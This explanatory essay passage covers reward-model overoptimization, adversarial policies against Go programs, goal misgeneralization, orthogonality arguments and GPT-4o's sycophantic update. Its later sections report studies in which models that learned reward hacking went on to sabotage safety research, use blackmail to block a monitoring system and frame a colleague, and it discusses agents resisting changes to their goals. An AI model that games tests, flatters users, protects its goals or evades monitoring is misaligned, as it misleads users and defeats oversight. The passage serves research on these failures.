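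Newer models showed a similar pattern with real facts. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for basketball games from around 2013 about 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Part of this difference comes from guessing, which gives 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on an open one. A model that knew the score of 68% of the games and guessed on the rest would average 84% on the yes-or-no questions, as GPT 5.4 did, so the fairer comparison is between 68% and 50%. More reasoning made little difference to how well models produced or checked facts.

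Models failed to check answers correctly when the facts had changed. After training on a new answer to an old question, the models in the controlled experiment gave the new answer but accepted both answers as true. They had never been trained on a statement that the old answer was now false. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder version of this mistake with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held a given position a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten.

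### What machine-checked proofs explain

Proof checkers are the closest thing to a perfect verifier. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a good verifier: its approvals match the truth, checking an answer takes far less work than producing one, and a generator trained against it cannot systematically get credit for false claims. It argues that verifiers meeting all three exist only in formal domains, such as proofs, program execution and the rules of games.

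In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Lean gives mathematicians a strong reason to trust the proofs, but it does not explain how the AI systems found them, since proof checkers don't propose ideas and had existed for decades while the problem remained open.

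In the success formula, the chance of success equals coverage if the checker accepts every correct proof and no wrong ones. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being a correct proof, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. If the chance per attempt is one in a trillion, that probability falls to about one in a million. A perfect verifier prevents selection errors, but the generator still has to produce correct proofs often enough for one to appear among the attempts.

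A checker can also confirm that a step is valid without indicating whether it is useful. Adding 1 to both sides of an equation is always valid but rarely helps. To choose among valid steps, a system needs a policy prior, an estimate of value, or enough computation to try many of them. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that one system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. A run that long allows a great deal of trial and error, and reliable checking can keep a system from building on its mistakes, but the system still needs a way to choose what to try next.

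Checkers may still contribute more than their role in the final search suggests, because developers can also use them to supply rewards during training. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note, however, that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof. A formal proof also establishes only the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that this statement expresses the theorem they meant.

### Choosing experiments without a checker

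In experimental research, nobody can check in advance whether an experiment is worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The first model then interprets the result and designs the next experiment. This repeats until the first model has used 40 hours on one processor or 120 hours have passed. Using the same second model for every test separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at carrying them out.

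The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. They compared models with the best human attempt by measuring how much computation each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computation and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

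These scores reflect both prediction and evaluation, but Jaffe and Sherburn also tested each more directly. To weaken evaluation, they withheld the scores and the scoring method from the models on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had received scores, so the comparison put the models at a disadvantage.

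When they received no scores, both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted its hidden-test scores poorly.

The researchers measured prediction by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation limited the lowest possible error to about 0.21. The best models had an average error about halfway between the two. A model can therefore choose experiments more efficiently than experts even when its forecasts are far from perfect. Running the experiment supplies the information the forecast lacked, although each mistaken forecast uses computation.

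The experts were still better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest ones measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Whether an improvement would appear again is a question of fact, so misjudging it is a prediction error, even though it affects how the model ranks its results.

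Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most adjusted or combined published methods. Neither these submissions nor the human ones contained a component that was missing from the literature. Every task supplied the problem, so TasteVal does not measure how well a model decides which problems are worth solving.

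## Errors that optimization exploits

A verifier that accepts some wrong answers limits how much a system can gain by drawing more samples. Choosing the highest-scoring answer, or training a model to produce high-scoring answers, can do more harm, because the score may keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

### Why selection finds errors

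Suppose a program scores many answers to a question, and each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average out to about zero across all the answers, but they tend to be positive among the high-scoring ones. An answer can score high because it is good or because its error is large, and usually it is some of both.

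Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. When both averages are zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With equal spreads, the fraction is one half, so half of any high score is error. If the errors were spread twice as widely as quality, four fifths would be error.

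The table shows what happens when the program returns the highest-scoring of *n* answers, a method called best-of-n.

| Answers drawn | Average score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The chosen answer is only half as good as its score suggests, but drawing more answers still improves it. Errors of this kind reduce the benefit of selection but never make the result worse.

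Other errors do no harm. For example, adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n still picks the same answer (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

### When the true gain disappears

Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large one falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors are instead normal, an answer that scores 10 is about 72 billion times as likely to have a quality of 5 and an error of 5 as a quality of 0 and an error of 10.

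Now suppose that the frequency of a large error of size x is proportional to 1/x⁴. An error of 7 is then only about four times as common as an error of 10, while a quality of 0 is still 90 times as common as a quality of 3, so a score of 10 probably belongs to an ordinary answer with a huge error. At a score of 100, the score gives almost no information about quality, because an error of 97 is only 1.13 times as common as an error of 100. The top-scoring answers are then hardly better than answers picked at random.

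Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the base model, can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. By giving answers with enormous errors slightly more often, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no better than it. For example, an answer that scores a million adds one point to the average even if the policy gives it once in a million answers. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

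The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models would overrate, but the best example they found was extremely improbable. A policy that used it in 1% of answers would be further from its starting point than one that picked the best of 60,000 answers, and its average score would hardly rise.

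Even errors with light tails can make optimization fail if their size depends on the quality of the answer. Suppose half the answers are good, with a quality of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are bad, with a quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. Good answers score higher on average, but about one bad answer in 15 scores above 3, compared with one good answer in 32,000. A program that draws many answers and returns the one with the highest score will therefore almost always return a bad one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that normally distributed errors can make this method, called best-of-n, worse than random choice in this way.

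A single rare answer can cause the same problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a base model with three possible answers, A, B and C. Their probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score ranks the two common answers correctly and overrates only the rare one. The exponential formula for the best policy under a penalty β gives these results:

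| Penalty β | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, optimization mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B is nearly gone, optimization can raise the score further only by replacing A with C.

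### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers usually train reward models by showing judges two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. To turn these choices into scores, they use the Bradley-Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe as standard. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

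1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

A network scores each answer. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that its scores gave to each judge's choice. If the network scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the judge chose A and 1.31 when the judge chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the comparisons don't determine any absolute level of quality.

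The comparisons also cover only certain kinds of answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn to reward length itself and keep giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length stops helping. Its predictions can be accurate on its training data but wrong for the answers a policy later learns to write.

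### The first systematic measurement

Measuring overoptimization requires many judgments of true quality, which are expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how both the proxy and the gold model scored its answers.

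They optimized in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

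The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how quickly the gold score improves at first, and b measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = e^(a/b − 1). For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, best-of-n works best at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. The whole gain would disappear at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers.

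Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores declined less under optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

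Independent normal error can explain why the gold score rose more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depended on quality, since the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

The effect does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

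### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the amount of data matters. For a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they proved that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the starting policy. Once K passes about log M, further optimization cannot add much and risks making the policy worse. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain closely followed the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to it, 500 times as much data would raise the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit nearly as well.

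Many developers now use *rubrics*, in which a language model checks an answer against a list of written criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and graded them every 20 steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. If a judge were always too generous by the same amount, its scores would be higher throughout, but the gap between the two judges would not grow. The stronger judge could still have errors that changed during training.

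Overoptimization can begin very close to the starting policy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that between steps 15 and 45 of training, a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% while its training reward rose. The model's divergence from its starting policy was still below 0.01. A limit on divergence that is safe for one reward may therefore be far too loose for another. Gao and colleagues had already warned that a small, targeted change to a policy can greatly alter its behavior.

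The exploited error can also be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologized persistently until its training collapsed.

Such failures seem uncommon under best-of-n with a modest number of answers. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at two answers and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, any selection made the results worse, and the loss by 32 answers ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points. More answers could still reveal errors too rare to show up among 32.

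### What reduces the effect

The simplest remedy is to optimize less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping early. The penalty changed how far the policy moved, but not the gold score at a given distance. Gui and colleagues used half of their labeled data to choose a maximum number of answers for each combination, then tested those limits on the other half. Across the six problem cases, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always drawing 32 answers.

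Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. If they do this k times at equal intervals and the constants stay the same, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula predicts an additional gain of b × d × log k. Retraining reduces the harm from unfamiliar answers, which b describes, but not the ordinary loss to random error, which is part of a.

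Yang and colleagues made the target less predictable by ignoring a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at each training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% when 50% of the criteria were ignored, compared with 50.4% when all were used. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

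Another option is to make the reward model more accurate on the best answers, which are the ones optimization selects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how different reward errors affect a policy as optimization increases. Ranking only the best 10% of answers correctly was enough for nearly optimal results at moderate divergence, even when all the others were misranked. Misranking the best answers made performance collapse. They therefore had a language model compare pairs of excellent answers and add criteria to the scoring rubrics that distinguished them. On health questions, a model trained with the original rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time, compared with 34.4% for one trained with the refined rubrics.

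### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy weights all pairs equally, but optimization makes some kinds of answers much more common than others. *CriticHack* (2026), which tests reward models that score robots from images, found that good overall accuracy can hide errors on the cases that optimization amplifies.

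Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each answer according to how much its score differs from the average. A reward model that scores three likely answers, from best to worst, as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 ranks them perfectly but provides almost no signal. If it scores them 1.0, 0.1 and 0.3 instead, it ranks the last two in the wrong order, but the policy quickly learns to prefer the best answer.

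In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's likely answers scores with low variance, however accurate the model is. In one experiment, they used a high-quality reward model as the true standard and made a version that ranked every pair correctly but barely separated the scores. On a common scale, its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31–0.63 for five ordinary reward models that were only 59–66% accurate on the policy's answers. Training with the perfectly accurate version raised true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first few passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect models raised true reward faster than training with the true standard.

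The advantage is temporary, because Razin and colleagues note that with longer training, true reward under an imperfect model levels off sooner and may fall. For best-of-n, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained, because the same model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers and similar scores to another's.

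Some reward model errors help training. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 0.6, the best answer worth 1 with probability 0.01, and otherwise a worthless one. The average is 0.31. In a simplified model of training, the upward push on each answer is its probability times how far its value is above the average. That is 0.114 for the mediocre answer and 0.007 for the best one, so training mostly reinforces the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer at 0, training would push it down and the best answer up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of error can speed up improvement in true reward, and shows that wrong scores for very unlikely answers usually have a negligible effect. But an answer too rare to affect early training may become common later, as C did in the three-answer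 example.

### Plans that work only in the model

The selection argument applies to errors in a world model as well as errors in an evaluator. A planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return, which equals the plan's true return plus an error. If a world model wrongly predicts that a plan will reach the goal, the planner will favor that plan just as it would if a reward model had overrated the result.

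In an early example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model on random play in a version of the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs. They then trained a policy entirely inside the model and rewarded it for surviving. In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing and could even make fireballs disappear as they formed, but these movements didn't work in the real game.

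Adding randomness to the model's forecasts made its errors harder to exploit. With very little randomness, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. With more randomness, it survived for only 918 steps in the model but 1,092 in the real game, over five times as many as before.

DreamerV3 and other newer agents that learn from imagined sequences still have this weakness. MuZero's policy prior offers some protection. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues showed that the search's choices approximately balance high estimated value against staying close to the prior, so the prior acts much like the penalty for moving away from a base model. Breadth-first search lacks this restraint, which is why it exposed the errors in MuZero's value function.

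### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

An opponent can also do the optimizing. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring around a small group of its opponent's stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo kept estimating a high chance of winning until it was too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

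KataGo had the exact rules and the right standard, which is to win, but its value network misjudged the safety of ring-shaped groups. A value is partly a prediction, and here the network wrongly predicted wins in games that KataGo was about to lose. Searching more positions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Ordinary opponents hardly ever create these positions, so millions of games of self-play had not corrected the mistake.

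In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of the attack, training through repeated rounds of attack and defense, and changing the network's design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general principle.

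### What observation can correct

Predictors and evaluators can therefore both be exploited, but they differ mainly in what happens after the agent acts. When the Doom player dies or KataGo loses the game, the result contradicts the forecast, so an agent that keeps learning can correct the mistake. When a policy exploits a wrong standard, the reward matches the forecast, and further training reinforces the behavior.

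A reward model can mispredict judges' choices, and new comparisons can correct those predictions. But the choices themselves may differ from what people want, which Gao and colleagues identify as a separate source of overoptimization that their experiments could not capture. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More judgments of the same kind would also have been favorable. To discover the mistake, somebody had to apply a better standard than the one used in training and check whether the hand was holding the ball.

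Observation corrects a wrong prediction only if the agent encounters the relevant situation, survives it and learns from it. An agent that no longer learns after its release can repeat the same wrong prediction indefinitely. Even when an error is corrected, a search or an opponent can look for the next one, as happened with the new attacks on Go programs.

A world model's forecasts can be compared automatically with what happens next at every step, but checking a standard requires another judgment, often a more expensive one. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could use it only for periodic tests.

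## The argument that misalignment is a failure of evaluation

The idea that experience corrects wrong forecasts but not wrong standards is one premise of a general argument about where misalignment comes from:

1. Knowledge of the world is compatible with almost any goal.
2. Evidence corrects bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal.
3. A system's reward function and learned values determine what it pursues.
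4. Misalignment is the competent pursuit of unintended ends, so the fault lies in the reward function or the learned values.

The conclusion depends mainly on premise 3. The first two premises imply that developers can't prevent misalignment just by improving prediction, as they could if knowledge led to good goals or if evidence corrected bad ones.

### Does knowledge lead to good goals?

Premise 1 is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superb predictor could therefore have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on an island. In the one-step decision rule, giving an agent a different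 final goal changes the rewards r and leaves the probabilities p the same.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that developers could easily give an agent whatever goal they chose.

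Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for AI as a threat to human existence depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. Skill at achieving given goals may be compatible with any goal. But people can also ask whether their goals are sensible, and a system with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do the same.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to change it. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to make paperclips. It may know exactly why people find this goal worthless. But it predicts that giving up the goal would lead to fewer paperclips, and it judges that outcome by its current goal.

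Dung also considers an argument from moral philosophy that a superintelligence would behave morally. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could presumably discover them. And if sincerely judging an act to be right always motivates a person to do it, the superintelligence would act on what it discovered. Dung answers that the second assumption only restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgment. A system could still write excellent ethics papers while harming people, though its moral judgments would not count as sincere.

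These replies show that great knowledge and bad goals can coexist, but not that training keeps the two independent. Dung leaves open whether developers could use almost any reward function to teach an agent to solve a wide range of real-world problems. If only some reward functions produce such broad ability, the most capable agents will have a narrower range of goals than the thesis allows. Goals can also limit knowledge, since an agent like MuZero may learn only the facts about the world that affect its reward.

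### Does evidence correct a wrong goal?

Bostrom also gives a reason to accept premise 2. An agent changes its subgoals when it gets new information, as a driver changes route when a road is closed. But an agent is more likely to achieve a final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to resist changes to its final goals. There are exceptions. For example, an agent might make keeping promises a final goal so that others will trust it.

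This reasoning applies to agents that understand their own goals and can protect them. Simpler agents can't resist training, and training often corrects a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated both the problem and the correction with simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

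This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. The reward function in CoinRun was correct, because it rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. However, during training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level had always earned the same reward.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. Other wrong goals persisted through more varied training. In a maze where the reward was cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over a fairly large area during training.

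*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the return in each level is between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best, it can keep the wrong goal.

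Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's *regret* is highest. Regret is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the coin has no regret when the coin is at the end of the level and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the method keeps selecting levels that expose the wrong goal. They prove that an agent within 0.02 of the best result by this measure loses at most 0.02 on any mix of levels. In their experiments, practical versions of the method made goal misgeneralization less common but did not eliminate it.

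The proof assumes that the reward function is reliable in the unusual levels. If the CoinRun reward function had also rewarded reaching the end of the level, moving the coin would not have corrected the agent's goal. Premise 2 therefore holds for a wrong reward function but is too strong for learned goals. Training can correct a learned goal if the reward is right and the agent encounters situations where the learned and intended goals require different actions.

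### What determines a system's goals?

In support of premise 3, Dung points out that developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including one they wrote badly. Some video game programs move in circles indefinitely because circling earns reward.

CoinRun shows that the reward function isn't the only influence on what a trained system pursues. Researchers therefore often divide alignment into two problems. *Outer alignment* means the reward function rewards what the designers want. *Inner alignment* means the trained system pursues what the reward function rewards. The CoinRun agent had outer alignment but not inner alignment.

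A system's learned parts may not all favor the same thing. Like DreamerV3, the CoinRun agent has an actor (its policy) and a critic (its value function). Langosco and colleagues tested the two separately. They first compared the values the critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference.

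They then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so if the actor had shared the critic's preference, it would have stayed there or returned. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

| Part of the agent | What it favored |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Reaching the coin |
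| Critic | Being at the end wall |
| Actor | Moving right, even past the wall |

The critic had learned the wrong values, but those values don't explain what the agent did at the wall, so some of the fault lay in the policy. The actor picks moves without using the critic's output, and it had learned a habit that matched the critic's values only while the wall was solid. Langosco and colleagues note that such a mismatch could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values.

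An agent's goals can also depend on rewards it no longer receives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained most of the agents a second time, usually with a different target. They then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings, many of which included colors or shapes it had never seen.

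The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairings they had held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents also continued to favor features of their first target after a second stage of training in which those features earned no reward. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

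A defender of premise 3 can attribute these lasting preferences to the earlier reward, but that doesn't explain why shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color did, since the rewards had favored neither. Brown and Young attribute this to a known tendency of the type of network they used. What an agent learns to value therefore depends on the order of training, the training situations and the design of the network, as well as the reward function.

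### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

The argument fits some cases well. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals in training, and it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

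A change in weights can have this effect even if every score is accurate. Suppose a model can give a frank answer or a flattering one:

| Answer | Main score | User approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

With the higher weight on approval, training favors flattery. The approval score correctly predicts what users will like, so better prediction wouldn't help. The fault is in the standard, which makes this a failure of outer alignment.

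OpenAI used a similar standard to decide whether to release the update. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and thumbs-up ratings are one of the measures the company uses in such trials. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

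The new signal was probably only one of the causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy in combination.

### When reward hacking spreads

The results of a study that Anthropic published in November 2025 are harder to explain by the reward alone. The study concerned *reward hacking*, or getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on Anthropic's own coding tasks, some of which had loopholes. The models learned about the loopholes from their prompts or from specially written documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to exploit the loopholes also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging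 safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

The models hacked the tests because the reward function rewarded passing them, and they found ways to pass without solving the problems. But nobody had rewarded them for sabotaging research.

The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was *inoculation prompting*, which adds a statement that the hacking is acceptable to the training prompt. The models still learned to hack, but the misbehavior spread much less. The reward function was the same with and without this statement, so it can't explain the difference.

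Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining teaches a model to associate reward hacking with misconduct in general. A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of giving the model permission to hack. The model behaves cooperatively in 95% of its attempts and like a rule-breaker in the other 5%. Without permission, it hacks in 1% of the cooperative attempts and 90% of the rule-breaking ones. About 83% of the rewarded hacks then come from rule-breaking attempts, so training strengthens rule-breaking in general. With permission, it hacks in 90% of both kinds of attempt. Only 5% of the rewarded hacks then come from rule-breaking attempts, which matches their share of all attempts, so rewarding the hacks doesn't favor rule-breaking.

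Jose and Stastny replicated the effect with a Llama model and 103 programming problems, whose tests they had made incorrect so that passing them generally required a hack. They then measured misalignment in other situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned. Models trained with the prompt also hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

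The researchers also tried to teach the model in advance that hacking was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterward, the model spoke favorably of hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not read the documents.

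Jose and Stastny also tested documents that linked reward hackers with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The model's existing association between the two was weak, and this time the documents worked as intended. Learning to hack made the model give significantly more consequentialist answers to moral questions, which it did not do without the documents. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. However, they tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have overridden the pretrained association.

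The exploitable reward was still necessary. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes, the models did not learn to hack or become more misaligned. The harm required both causes, as in the smoking and asbestos example, so there is no single correct way to say how much of it came from the reward and how much from what the models had learned before.

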